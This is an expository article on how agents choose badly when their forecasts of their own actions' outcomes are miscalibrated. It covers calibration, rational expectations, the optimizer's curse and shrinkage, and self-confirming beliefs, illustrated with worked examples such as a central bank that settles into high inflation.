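# Planning by learned agents whose forecasts of their own actions' outcomes are miscalibrated

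## Forecasting the results of one's own actions

An agent plans when it chooses among actions by predicting their results. The agent may be a person, a firm, a central bank or a computer program. A learned agent bases its predictions on data or its own experience, and these predictions can be systematically wrong. For example, a program that writes software may overestimate how often its code will work. Decision theory and economics have mostly studied planners whose predictions are accurate. A planner with inaccurate predictions can reason correctly from them and still choose badly. How badly it chooses depends on which predictions are wrong and whether it discovers the errors.

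### Choosing by expected value

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of such a choice. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. For each action the agent also has an outcome forecast, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the results of that action, supposing it takes that action. The agent multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the products action by action, and takes the action with the highest total. Here is an agent that can take a bet or decline it:

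| Action | Outcome | Utility | Probability the agent assigns | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | Win | +10 | 0.9 | +9 |
| Take the bet | Lose | −20 | 0.1 | −2 |
| Decline | Nothing changes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an agent can take a bet that gains 10 if it wins and loses 20 if it doesn't. The agent forecasts a 90% chance of winning, so it calculates an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Declining is worth 0, so the agent bets. If bets of this kind actually win 60% of the time, the true expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the agent loses an average of 2 per bet.

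The size of a forecasting error is a poor guide to how much the agent loses because of it. The bet is worth 30*p* − 20 at a winning probability of *p*, which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. If the true probability had been 70%, the agent's forecast would still have been 20 points too high, but betting would have been right. An agent that believes the probability is 68% when it is actually 65% is off by only 3 points, but it wrongly takes the bet and loses half a unit on average.

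There is, however, a general ceiling on the damage. Regret is the true expected value of the best available option minus that of the option the agent chose. Write T for an option's true expected value, B for the value the agent believes it has, and *e* for the largest gap between the two on any option. Let *b* be the truly best option and *c* the one the agent chooses. Then:

- T(*b*) ≤ B(*b*) + *e*, because no option's error is larger than *e*;
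- B(*b*) ≤ B(*c*), because the agent chose the option with the highest believed value;
- B(*c*) ≤ T(*c*) + *e*, again because no error is larger than *e*.

Together these give T(*b*) ≤ T(*c*) + 2*e*, so regret is at most 2*e*. In the example, the largest error is 9 (the agent values the bet at +7 instead of −2), so the bound is 18, while the actual regret is 2. The bound is loose here partly because the agent values declining exactly right. Regret reaches 2*e* only when the agent overrates a bad option by the full *e*, underrates the best one by the same amount, and breaks the resulting tie in favor of the bad option.

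If B is T plus the same constant for every option, the differences between options stay the same, so the error changes no choice. An agent that overrated everything by 9 would value the bet at +7 and declining at +9. It would correctly decline, though it would get less than it forecast. Equal errors in *probability* can change the choice, because the stakes differ between options. Overestimating the probability of winning by 30 percentage points adds 9 to the estimated value of this bet, 0.9 to that of a bet with a tenth of the stakes, and nothing to that of declining.

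### Calibration and discrimination

One outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good, since a bet with a 90% chance of winning can lose. Over many forecasts, the stated probabilities can be compared with how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if the two match, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. The betting agent is overconfident, meaning that its mean forecast probability of success is higher than its actual success rate, here by 30 percentage points.

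Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the forecasts separate the cases that succeed from those that fail, whatever their average level. Accuracy, which is how close forecasts are to what happens, depends on both. It is often measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that scores of this family split into a term for calibration and a term for sharpness, which is how close the probabilities come to 0 or 1. Two forecasters can therefore have the same score when one is poorly calibrated and the other lacks sharpness.

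An agent's forecasts can be calibrated and still not help it choose between actions. Suppose an agent has used two methods equally often for a recurring task, and one works 90% of the time and the other 30%. Its overall success rate is 60%. If it forecasts 60% for every attempt, it is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell from its forecasts which method is better. If it chooses between them by tossing a coin, it will succeed 60% of the time, when it could succeed 90% of the time by always using the better one.

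Malik and colleagues make the same observation about learned world models, which are fitted to data to predict what follows a given action in a given state. They also prove that a calibrated model gives correct expected values. As the two-method example shows, these values are correct on average over the cases in the data but can be wrong for individual actions. Malik and colleagues further argue that a planner is much better off with calibration than with sharpness. That may be true in many applications, but the choice between the two methods is an exception.

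An example of the reverse fault comes from medicine. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) discusses two models that predict a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. On the records of 2 million British patients, the two discriminated about equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treated every man aged 35 to 74 whose predicted risk reached 20%, they would treat 110 men in a thousand using QRISK2 and 206 using NICE Framingham.

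If the doctors had instead had room for exactly 110 men, they could have taken the 110 with the highest predicted risk under either model and probably done about equally well. An agent relies mostly on discrimination when it ranks options using forecasts from one source, but it also needs the level of the forecast to be right when it compares an option with a fixed alternative, such as not treating or not betting.

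### Rational expectations and coherence

Economists commonly assume something stronger than calibration. Write *q*(*o* | *a*) for the probability the agent gives to outcome *o*, supposing it takes action *a*, and *p*(*o* | *a*) for the true probability, both relative to the information the agent has when it chooses. Rational expectations is the assumption that

*q*(*o* | *a*) = *p*(*o* | *a*), for every action *a* and every outcome *o*.

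Each option's believed expected value then equals its true expected value, so regret is zero. The agent that forecasts 60% for both of its methods is calibrated but does not have rational expectations. It knows which method it is about to use, and the true probabilities given that knowledge are 90% and 30%. In medical prediction, a similar standard requires a correct risk for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues call "utopic".

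The assumption goes back to Muth (1961), *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, which considers markets where firms decide how much to produce before they know the price. Muth proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory. He meant this as a description of firms, not advice to them, and he did not claim that their predictions are perfect or identical. Bad weather can still cut the harvest and push the price above what firms expected, but as Sargent explains in *Rational Expectations*, the claim is that such errors are not consistently in one direction. Muth's worked examples required only that the average price match the expected one. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, credits Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott with first applying the idea to whole probability distributions,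 in 1971, which is how the equation above states it.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice is far less demanding. Its axioms are conditions on an agent's preferences among actions. An agent that meets them behaves as if it maximised expected utility under some coherent set of probabilities, meaning one that obeys the rules of probability. The axioms constrain *q* but do not involve *p*, so the agent that loses 2 a bet can satisfy all of them.

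*Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2007) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he correctly updates his beliefs by Bayes's rule. He concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his ideas, because he gave no probability to being less than brilliant.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must assign probability one in advance to being well calibrated. Oakes (1985) showed that no set of starting beliefs can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of outcomes. An agent therefore has to compare its forecasts with outcomes to find out whether they are calibrated.

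### Why theorists assume accurate forecasts

Muth defended the stronger assumption by arguing that if economic theory predicted prices substantially better than firms did, someone who knew the theory could profit by speculating, running a firm or selling forecasts. Those opportunities disappear only when the firms' aggregate expectation matches the theory's prediction. Sargent adds that people who forecast the same price repeatedly have reason to drop a rule that keeps producing bad forecasts.

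The assumption was also convenient, because an economist who makes it doesn't need to measure anyone's expectations. The model supplies them, and the economist can then compute the effects of a policy change. Moll's history of the early papers gives this convenience a lot of weight.

Doubts about these arguments are nearly as old as the arguments themselves. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, found the literature "strangely vague" about how agents could come to have rational expectations. He noted that whether competition drives out bad forecasters depends on how costly and difficult good forecasting is.

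Moll's objection is more specific and concerns macroeconomic models in which households differ in income and wealth. A household in such a model cares about wages and interest rates, not its neighbours' savings. But market-clearing wages and interest rates depend on how income and wealth are spread across the whole population, so a household with rational expectations has to forecast that entire distribution to forecast an interest rate. Moll imagines living in one of these models and considering a mortgage, which would require him to predict the asset holdings of everyone in the economy. Economists struggle with this problem even with their best numerical methods, and he finds it implausible that real households solve it. Rational expectations also lose their convenience in these models, because they make the computation harder.

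Muth anticipated a milder form of this complaint, writing that his hypothesis did not assert that the "scratch work" of entrepreneurs resembles the equations. This is a fair but partial answer, because some process still has to lead the household to the right forecast, and the harder the problem, the less obvious it is what that process could be. Moll rejects only rational expectations about market prices, and keeps the assumptions that agents optimise and that markets clear. He suggests that agents in the models should forecast prices directly, and names reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, as one promising approach.

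The case for rational expectations looks even weaker for a single learned agent. Muth observed that differences between firms matter little in the aggregate as long as their errors are not strongly correlated. A robot acting alone has no other robots whose errors could offset its own, and usually no speculator stands to profit from correcting them. Sargent's argument from repetition still applies, but only to forecasts that the agent tests through experience.

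### Untried actions and borrowed data

If the agent keeps betting because it believes it has a 90% chance of winning, it will have won only about sixty times after a hundred bets, and any reasonable learning rule will lower its forecast until the bet no longer looks worth taking. Suppose instead that the bet wins 80% of the time, for an expected value of +4, but the agent believes the chance is 50%, for an expected value of −5. The agent declines, sees no result, and has no reason to decide differently the next time. Malik and colleagues describe the same problem in model-based planning, where an agent may never try an action if its learned model wrongly gives that action no chance of leading to a good state.

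An agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. An untried action is one that the policy never or hardly ever takes, so experience does not test the agent's forecast for it. In the reversed example, the agent's belief fits all the data that acting on it produces but is false about another action. Economists call such a belief self-confirming. Checking the agent's record would not expose the error, because the record contains only tried actions, and the forecasts for those may be perfectly calibrated.

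A probability also does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Gilboa and colleagues compare a coin that has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses with a coin one knows nothing about. A forecaster who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 50% for both.

An agent can also learn about actions from records of what others did, but it then needs to distinguish intervening, where it sets the action itself, from observing, where it only sees the action in data. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones, and a drug reduces the death rate from 50% to 30% among severe patients and from 5% to 3% among mild ones. The doctors give the drug to 90 of the severe patients and 10 of the mild ones. On average, about 27 of the 100 treated patients will die, and between 9 and 10 of the 100 untreated patients will.

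An agent that knows only which patients got the drug and which died will forecast that 27% die with the drug and just under 10% without it. Both forecasts are calibrated when these doctors choose whom to treat, but they are badly wrong about what would happen if the agent chose for all 200 patients. If everyone got the drug, 16.5% would die, and if nobody did, 27.5% would, so the forecasts also rank the two options in the wrong order. They are wrong because the death rates in the records reflect both the drug's effect and the doctors' reasons for giving it.

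In rational expectations, *p*(*o* | *a*) has to be the probability under intervention, which statisticians often write *p*(*o* | do(*a*)). The agent could get closer to this probability with records of how ill each patient was, or with a trial that assigns the drug at random, but not with more records of the kind it already has.

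## An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate

In the drug example, the doctors' choice of patients distorted the records. An agent's own choice among its options can also make its forecasts misleading, even if its initial estimates are unbiased. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Their paper opens with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment. The analysis seems fair, but she is sceptical, and Smith and Winkler argue that she has good reason to be.

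An option's true value here means the expected value that analysts would calculate if they had unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000 and produce only an estimate, which is the true value plus an error. The estimate is unbiased if the error averages zero over many repetitions of the study. Post-decision surprise is the value the client eventually gets minus the estimate for the option she chose, and a negative surprise is a disappointment.

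The client picks the option with the highest estimate, which may be highest because the option is good or because its error is large and positive. Her choice therefore favours positive errors, and she should expect the outcome to fall short of the estimate, even if the estimates for all the options are unbiased. If she picked an option at random, unbiased estimates would give her an average surprise of zero.

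The proof is short. Write V for an option's estimate and T for its true value, and again let *b* be the truly best option and *c* the one the client chooses. Then V(*c*) ≥ V(*b*), because she chose the highest estimate, and T(*c*) ≤ T(*b*), because *b* is the best. Subtracting gives

V(*c*) − T(*c*) ≥ V(*b*) − T(*b*).

The right-hand side averages zero, because the estimate for *b* is unbiased and the errors don't affect which option is truly best. The left-hand side, the client's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the disappointment averages exactly zero only if the errors never lead to a wrong choice.

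### How large the disappointment is

Suppose three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth nothing, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. If the standard deviation were $1 million, the client would on average get $850,000 less than the estimate.

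The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, though at a diminishing rate. Smith and Winkler give values of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. A textbook passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a value of around 2 for thirty.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because errors are less likely to determine which estimate is highest. The 2006 paper illustrated this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment look much too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in a *Correction to* the paper, and some of them are below. Some later teaching material, such as Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019), still reprints the old figures.

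| Gap Δ between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment (2006, wrong) | Expected disappointment (corrected) | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Disappointment is different from regret. When all three options are worth zero, disappointment is at its highest, but regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. When the gap is 1, the client chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses 1 or 2 when she does, so her average regret is at least 0.27. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is the over-optimistic valuation and that the decision may be fine. The valuation still matters if the client uses it to set a budget or to decide whether to invest at all.

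The figures above assume independent errors, but Smith and Winkler expect real errors to be positively correlated. For example, estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. Two options might have equal value, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the client picks an option with a high estimate. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so her average disappointment is zero.

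### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler advise analysts to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the value before the study. Bayes's rule then gives a posterior distribution, and the analyst ranks the options by its mean. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the formula is

posterior mean = *m* + *w*(V − *m*), with *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

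where *m* is the prior mean, τ is the prior standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards *m*. The less reliable the estimate, the smaller the weight *w* and the stronger the pull.

Suppose investments of a certain kind are worth 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An analyst has estimated the value of a familiar one and a novel one:

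| | Familiar investment | Novel investment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate V | 50 | 60 |
| Standard deviation of the error σ | 5 | 20 |
| Weight *w* | 100 / 125 = 0.8 | 100 / 500 = 0.2 |
| Posterior mean | 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48 | 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 |

The novel investment has the higher estimate, but the familiar one is the better choice. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels contain large random errors, and one box is labeled 60.

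Posterior means avoid the curse if the prior is correct. An unbiased estimate is right on average over the errors a study could have made, with the true value held fixed. But when the client decides, she knows the estimates and not the true values. A posterior mean averages over the true values that could lie behind those estimates, so it is each option's expected true value given what she knows. The same estimates determine which option she chooses, so an option's coming out on top adds no information about its value. Her expected surprise is therefore zero for the chosen option, as it is for the others.

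*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the decisions also improve on average, since the option with the highest posterior mean has the highest expected true value given the estimates. The improvement comes only from cases where shrinkage changes the choice. If all the options have the same prior and equally reliable estimates, every estimate gets the same weight and the ranking doesn't change.

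This helps explain a result in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which compared ways of correcting the estimate for the winner of a randomised experiment. In the paper's simulations, uncorrected estimates were best for avoiding regret. For predicting how well the winner would do, cross-fitting was best when the treatments were similar, and the uncorrected estimate was best when they were very different. Cross-fitting uses separate parts of the data to choose the winner and to estimate its value.

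### When the prior is wrong

Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get the prior. This objection is serious because the guarantee of zero expected surprise depends on the prior matching the distribution of true values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that a very wide prior barely changes the estimates, so most of the curse remains. It also suggests that an analyst's prior will usually be too wide, because it reflects the analyst's ignorance as well as the real variation between options.

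In the investment example, suppose the analyst sets τ to 20 when it is really 10. The weight for the novel investment rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and its posterior mean from 44 to 50, while the familiar investment's posterior mean rises only from 48 to about 49.4. The client now chooses the novel investment and should expect to be disappointed by 6. If she had taken the estimate of 60 at face value, she would have made the same wrong choice and should have expected to be disappointed by 16.

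An error in the prior mean can do similar damage. If the analyst sets *m* to 50 instead of 40 but gets the spread right, the posterior mean is 52 for the novel investment and 50 for the familiar one. The prior mean has a weight of 1 − *w*, so the error of 10 adds 8 to the novel investment and only 2 to the familiar one. The less reliable an option's estimate is, the more it needs a prior and the more a bad prior distorts it.

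Smith and Winkler suggest learning the prior from data with a hierarchical model, in which the analyst is also uncertain about the prior mean. Each estimate then shrinks towards a mixture of the analyst's initial guess at that mean and the average of all the estimates, so a bad initial guess does less harm.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use past online experiments at Meta to estimate the spread of true effects. Their hybrid method shrinks an estimate less if it is very far from the prior mean. In their simulations, ordinary shrinkage with a correct prior removed the bias from selection. But when extreme effects were much more common than the prior implied, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction, because it shrank results that really were exceptional too much. The hybrid method was more accurate than uncorrected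 estimates in every simulation with a wrong prior.

They also tested the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with using the unadjusted first result, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the second result by 12%, and the hybrid method by 21%. This is a company's test of its own method, but repeated experiments are a good check on the predictions. The result is less reassuring for the executive, who may have few past investments that resemble the innovative one.

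Ben-Haim's own method doesn't use a prior. The client sets the minimum value she needs, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard deviations without the true value falling below that minimum. If she needs 40, the estimate for the novel investment could be too high by one standard deviation, (60 − 40) / 20, and the estimate for the familiar one by two, (50 − 40) / 5, so she picks the familiar one. If she needs 55, she picks the novel one, since the estimate for the familiar one is already too low. She still has to judge how large the errors are, and the method doesn't give her a value to expect.

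A reader commenting on *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 post on the same problem, would rather rank options by several rough lines of evidence than by one model with a Bayesian correction. The reader argues that successful forecasters in most fields work that way. This may well produce better estimates, but if they contain any errors, picking the highest will still favour options that have been overestimated.

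The analyst can also get a second, independent estimate of each option, choose an option using the first set of estimates, and value it using the second. If the second estimates are unbiased, the expected surprise is zero whatever the prior, but the analyst makes the choice with only part of the data.

### Calibration after selection

Forecasts can be calibrated over all options and still be miscalibrated over the ones an agent chooses. Suppose a company has 32 oil fields with two possible drilling sites in each. Half the fields are good, and a well succeeds 80% of the time in a good field and 20% of the time in a bad one. The company runs a separate test at each site, which correctly identifies whether the field is good or bad three times out of four. A good test result implies a 65% chance of success (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%), and a bad one implies 35%. Over all 64 sites, these forecasts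 are perfectly calibrated.

The company drills one well in each field, at the site with the higher forecast. On average, it drills 22 wells with a forecast of 65%, of which about 61% succeed, and 10 wells with a forecast of 35%, of which 26% succeed. Both groups do worse than forecast because the company ignores the other site's test, which is also evidence about the field. If it used both tests, it would forecast 74% when both are good, 50% when they differ and 26% when both are bad, and these forecasts would remain calibrated after selection. Another comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes the general point that separate Bayesian estimates can still suffer from the curse if they leave out information shared by the options.

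Mudd and colleagues describe a related case, in which a company tests a single change many times and estimates its effect using only the tests that passed. Shrinkage alone doesn't correct this estimate, because the failed tests are also evidence about the change's effect.

The agent can discover this kind of error from experience, because the error concerns actions it takes. A client who compares estimates with results over many decisions will find the estimates too high on average. If she subtracts the average shortfall from every future estimate, the ranking stays the same, so she will still choose options with unreliable estimates too often.

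The problem is harder when an agent uses a predictive model to make a separate choice for each person or situation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) considers models that assign treatments to patients, discounts to customers or refugees to cities. Researchers often use such a model both to design the assignment and to predict how much it will help. Of the 55 *Management Science* papers in the paper's sample, 53 evaluated their proposals with a model in this way.

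Bastani and colleagues prove that the predicted benefit can be far too high even if the model is accurate and calibrated on past data, past assignments were random, and the researchers use separate data for design and evaluation. Such a model can still consistently overestimate outcomes for certain people in certain cities, and the new assignment will send more of those people there. A second model, fitted to fresh data by the same method, is likely to have the same bias, so it won't expose the error. Using a second estimate works only if that estimate is unbiased. A robot that plans with a learned model of physics can have the same problem when it searches for the action with the best predicted result.

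To see how large the effect could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee programme in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still predicted employment gains of around 60%, compared with 22–75% in published studies of real programmes. The published gains may still be real. After seeing the criticism, one of the research groups produced new estimates without a predictive model, and Bastani and colleagues accept these as rigorous evidence of a benefit.

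Evaluations of this kind use only people whom the old, random assignment happened to send where the new one would have sent them. The evaluator averages these people's actual results, giving more weight to those who had a low probability of being sent there. If the evaluator knows the probabilities and tests the new assignment on data not used to design it, the estimate is unbiased. But with many cities, few people may match, and the estimate can be very noisy.

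## A central bank whose false belief fits all its data

Unlike the decision analyst's client, an agent with a self-confirming belief can't discover its error by comparing forecasts with results. Sargent developed the best-known example, in which the agent is a central bank, to explain the rise and fall of American inflation in the late twentieth century.

In the 1970s, American economists were debating whether a government could keep unemployment down by accepting higher inflation. In the example it can't. Let *a* be the inflation rate the bank plans and π the rate that occurs, which differs from *a* by a random amount that averages zero. Unemployment, in per cent, is

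*u* = 5 − (π − *a*).

The public foresees planned inflation and allows for it in wages and prices, so only surprise inflation lowers unemployment. Since surprises average zero, average unemployment is 5% whatever the bank plans. The bank wants to minimise *u*² + π². Its best plan is therefore zero inflation, for a loss of 5² + 0² = 25. (Random shocks add the same amount to the loss under every plan, and the figures here leave it out.)

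The bank, however, believes in a fixed trade-off, *u* = *c* − π, and estimates it from its data. While the plan stays the same, inflation varies only by surprise, and each extra point of inflation comes with one point less unemployment. The fitted line therefore has slope −1 and passes through the averages, *a* for inflation and 5 for unemployment, so *c* = 5 + *a*. Given this line, the bank expects a loss of (*c* − *a*)² + *a*², which is smallest when *a* = *c*/2.

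Suppose the bank starts with zero inflation and, after each change of plan, waits for enough new data to fit the line again:

| Planned inflation | Line the bank fits to the new data | Inflation it plans next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *u* = 5 − π | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | *u* = 7.5 − π | 3.75 |
| 3.75 | *u* = 8.75 − π | 4.375 |
| … | … | … |
| 5 | *u* = 10 − π | 5 |

At 5% inflation the bank expects 5% unemployment and gets it, and the surprises keep matching the slope it believes in. It believes zero inflation would raise unemployment to 10% and its loss from 50 to 100. In fact, unemployment would stay at 5% and the loss would fall to 25, so the bank's regret is 25. *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles*, an online economics lecture from QuantEcon, computes the same equilibrium and notes that the bank's line matches the truth only on the equilibrium path.

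The bank makes the same kind of mistake as the agent that learned about a drug from hospital records. It uses data on what happens when inflation changes by accident to forecast what would happen if it changed inflation on purpose.

### Self-confirming policies

Game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player's beliefs are self-confirming, and each player chooses the best action given those beliefs. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Self-Confirming Policies*, apply the idea to a single agent that faces the same decision again and again. An action and a belief form a self-confirming equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

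- **Confirmed beliefs:** the agent gives probability one to hypotheses that predict the same long-run data as the truth does, given the action it takes.
- **Subjective best reply:** the action maximises the agent's expected utility under that belief.

Battigalli and colleagues illustrate the definition with an urn of 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. A player who doesn't know these numbers bets on a colour before each draw and learns only whether she has won. If she always bets on green, she wins 39% of the time. That is more than a third, so she may conclude that green is the most common colour and keep betting on it, even though black would win half the time. She may have tried black early on and given up after an unlucky run.

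In the inflation example, the bank's possible hypotheses have the form *u* = *k* − π + *da*, where *k* is unemployment at zero inflation and *d* is the direct effect of planned inflation. While the bank plans 5%, its data determine the slope of −1 and the sum *k* + 5*d* = 10, but not *k* and *d* separately. The bank believes *k* = 10 and *d* = 0, which fits the data as well as the true values, *k* = 5 and *d* = 1. It can't distinguish the two by collecting more data while it still plans 5%.

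The opposite mistake can also be self-confirming. Suppose the trade-off is real, with *u* = 5 − π, but the bank believes that planned inflation has no effect on unemployment. It plans zero inflation, expects 5% unemployment and gets it. Planning 2.5% would have brought unemployment down to 2.5% and halved the loss, from 25 to 12.5. Giving equal weight to the two theories isn't enough to protect the bank. In the original economy, a bank that does so can still settle at 2.5% inflation, where versions of both theories fit its data.

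Sargent (2008) draws on this kind of learning to warn more generally that people who copy long-established practices assume only good ones survive, when bad ones sometimes do too.

### Whether to experiment

The bank could discover its error by planning zero inflation for a while, but it expects this to raise its loss from 50 to 100. If it is certain of its theory, it also expects to learn nothing.

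A bank that has some doubt about its belief has more reason to try zero inflation. Suppose it gives probability *q* to the theory that planned inflation has no effect, discounts the future by 5% a year, and chooses between staying at 5% inflation and trying zero. If the theory is right, zero inflation reduces the bank's loss by 25 a year from now on, with a present value of 500. If the theory is wrong, each year of the trial adds 50 to the loss. When a single year would settle the question, the trial is worthwhile if 500*q* > 50(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above 9%. If the data are so noisy that the trial must last ten years, the added loss if the theory is wrong rises to about 400, and *q* must be above 45%.

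Battigalli and colleagues make the same point about a monopolist who thinks demand is probably too low to be worth producing for. If prices are noisy and she is only moderately patient, she may be right not to test this belief. They see no easy solution for governments either, since large experiments can be very costly and small ones may not show what a national policy would do.

In a later essay, *Self Confirming Equilibrium and Lucas Critique*, Fudenberg and Levine discuss how greater patience helps correct some false beliefs more than others. Very patient players experiment enough to reject false beliefs about what directly follows their own unusual moves. But false beliefs about play two or more steps away from what normally happens can last, however patient the players are. For example, a player might be wrong about how others would respond to a move that only a second player could make,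 and the second player may have no reason to try it.

### The least wrong hypothesis

Even running an experiment may not correct the bank's false belief, because the bank's model may not allow for the true explanation of the result. An agent's model is misspecified if none of the hypotheses it contains is true. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined Berk-Nash equilibrium for agents with such models in 2016.

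Suppose each hypothesis θ in the family gives a forecast *q*θ(*o* | *a*), and the agent takes action *a* with frequency *f*(*a*). The misfit of θ is

Σ*a* *f*(*a*) Σ*o* *p*(*o* | *a*) ln [ *p*(*o* | *a*) / *q*θ(*o* | *a*) ].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast is from the true probabilities. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. With enough data, a Bayesian agent's belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest misfit. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent assigns probability only to these hypotheses, and every action it takes is optimal given that belief. If the smallest misfit is zero, the equilibrium is also self-confirming. An untried action has a frequency of zero, so a hypothesis's errors about that action do not add to its misfit.

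To see how much the family matters, suppose a rule forces the bank to plan zero inflation in one year out of ten. Surprise inflation has a standard deviation of one point. In the other nine years the bank plans whatever looks best given all its data:

| What the bank is able to believe | What it comes to believe | Its plan in other years |
|---|---|---|
| A point of inflation always lowers unemployment by one point; only the intercept is unknown | *u* = 9.1 − π | 4.5% |
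| The slope is also unknown, but planned and surprise inflation have the same effect | *u* = 6.5 − 0.58π | 2.8% |
| Planned and surprise inflation may have different effects | *u* = 5 − (π − *a*) | 0% |

All three banks see unemployment of 5% in the experimental years, but only the third can use the experiment properly. The first can respond only by lowering its estimate of the intercept a little, and its line then fits neither the experimental years nor the usual ones. It forecasts 9.1% unemployment at zero inflation and 4.6% at its usual inflation rate. The second bank estimates a single slope from both planned changes in inflation, which don't affect unemployment, and surprise changes, which do, so its estimate falls between zero and the effect of a surprise.

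The second bank's situation also explains why a bank may leave the trap by chance. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) studies a government that gives recent data more weight than old data. Its belief first approaches the self-confirming one. Then a chance run of shocks makes unemployment seem less responsive to inflation, so the government plans less inflation. Unemployment doesn't rise, and once the data include this planned change, the trade-off looks even weaker. The government ends up close to zero inflation.

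QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* compares these escapes to the arrival of Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the US Federal Reserve in 1979 and brought inflation down. In the model, the escapes are temporary. Once planned inflation stops varying, surprises are again the only source of variation in the recent inflation data, so the trade-off reappears in the government's estimates and it drifts back to high inflation. The simulations show that this kind of learning could produce a rise and fall in inflation, though other explanations could fit the same history.

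### Learning that makes the choice worse

The bank's belief does no further damage once it has settled, but *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes an agent whose choices get worse the more it learns. The agent is certain that its ability is higher than it is, and it uses Bayes's rule to learn about something else that affects its results. The paper's main example is a team member who overrates himself. When the team's results disappoint him, he decides that his colleagues are less able than he thought and takes more control. This makes the results worse, and he blames his colleagues again.

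A numerical version makes the process easier to follow. A manager's ability is 0, but he is certain it is 1. His team's quality is also 0, and he initially estimates it correctly. He chooses how much freedom to give the team, and the best amount equals its quality. Output is

ability + quality − 0.8 × |freedom − quality|,

plus noise. (The paper requires a smooth loss function, but this one makes the arithmetic simpler.) The manager holds each choice until the average output is clear, then finds the team quality that would explain it:

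| Freedom he gives | Output he expects | Average output | Quality he then infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.56 |
| −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −1.05 |
| −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 | −1.49 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −5 | −4 | −4 | −5 |

If someone else had fixed the amount of freedom at 0, his estimate would have stopped at −0.56 and output would have stayed at 0. Because he can act on what he learns, he ends up losing 4, four times his overconfidence. The process stops only when output is as bad as he expects from a team he thinks is terrible.

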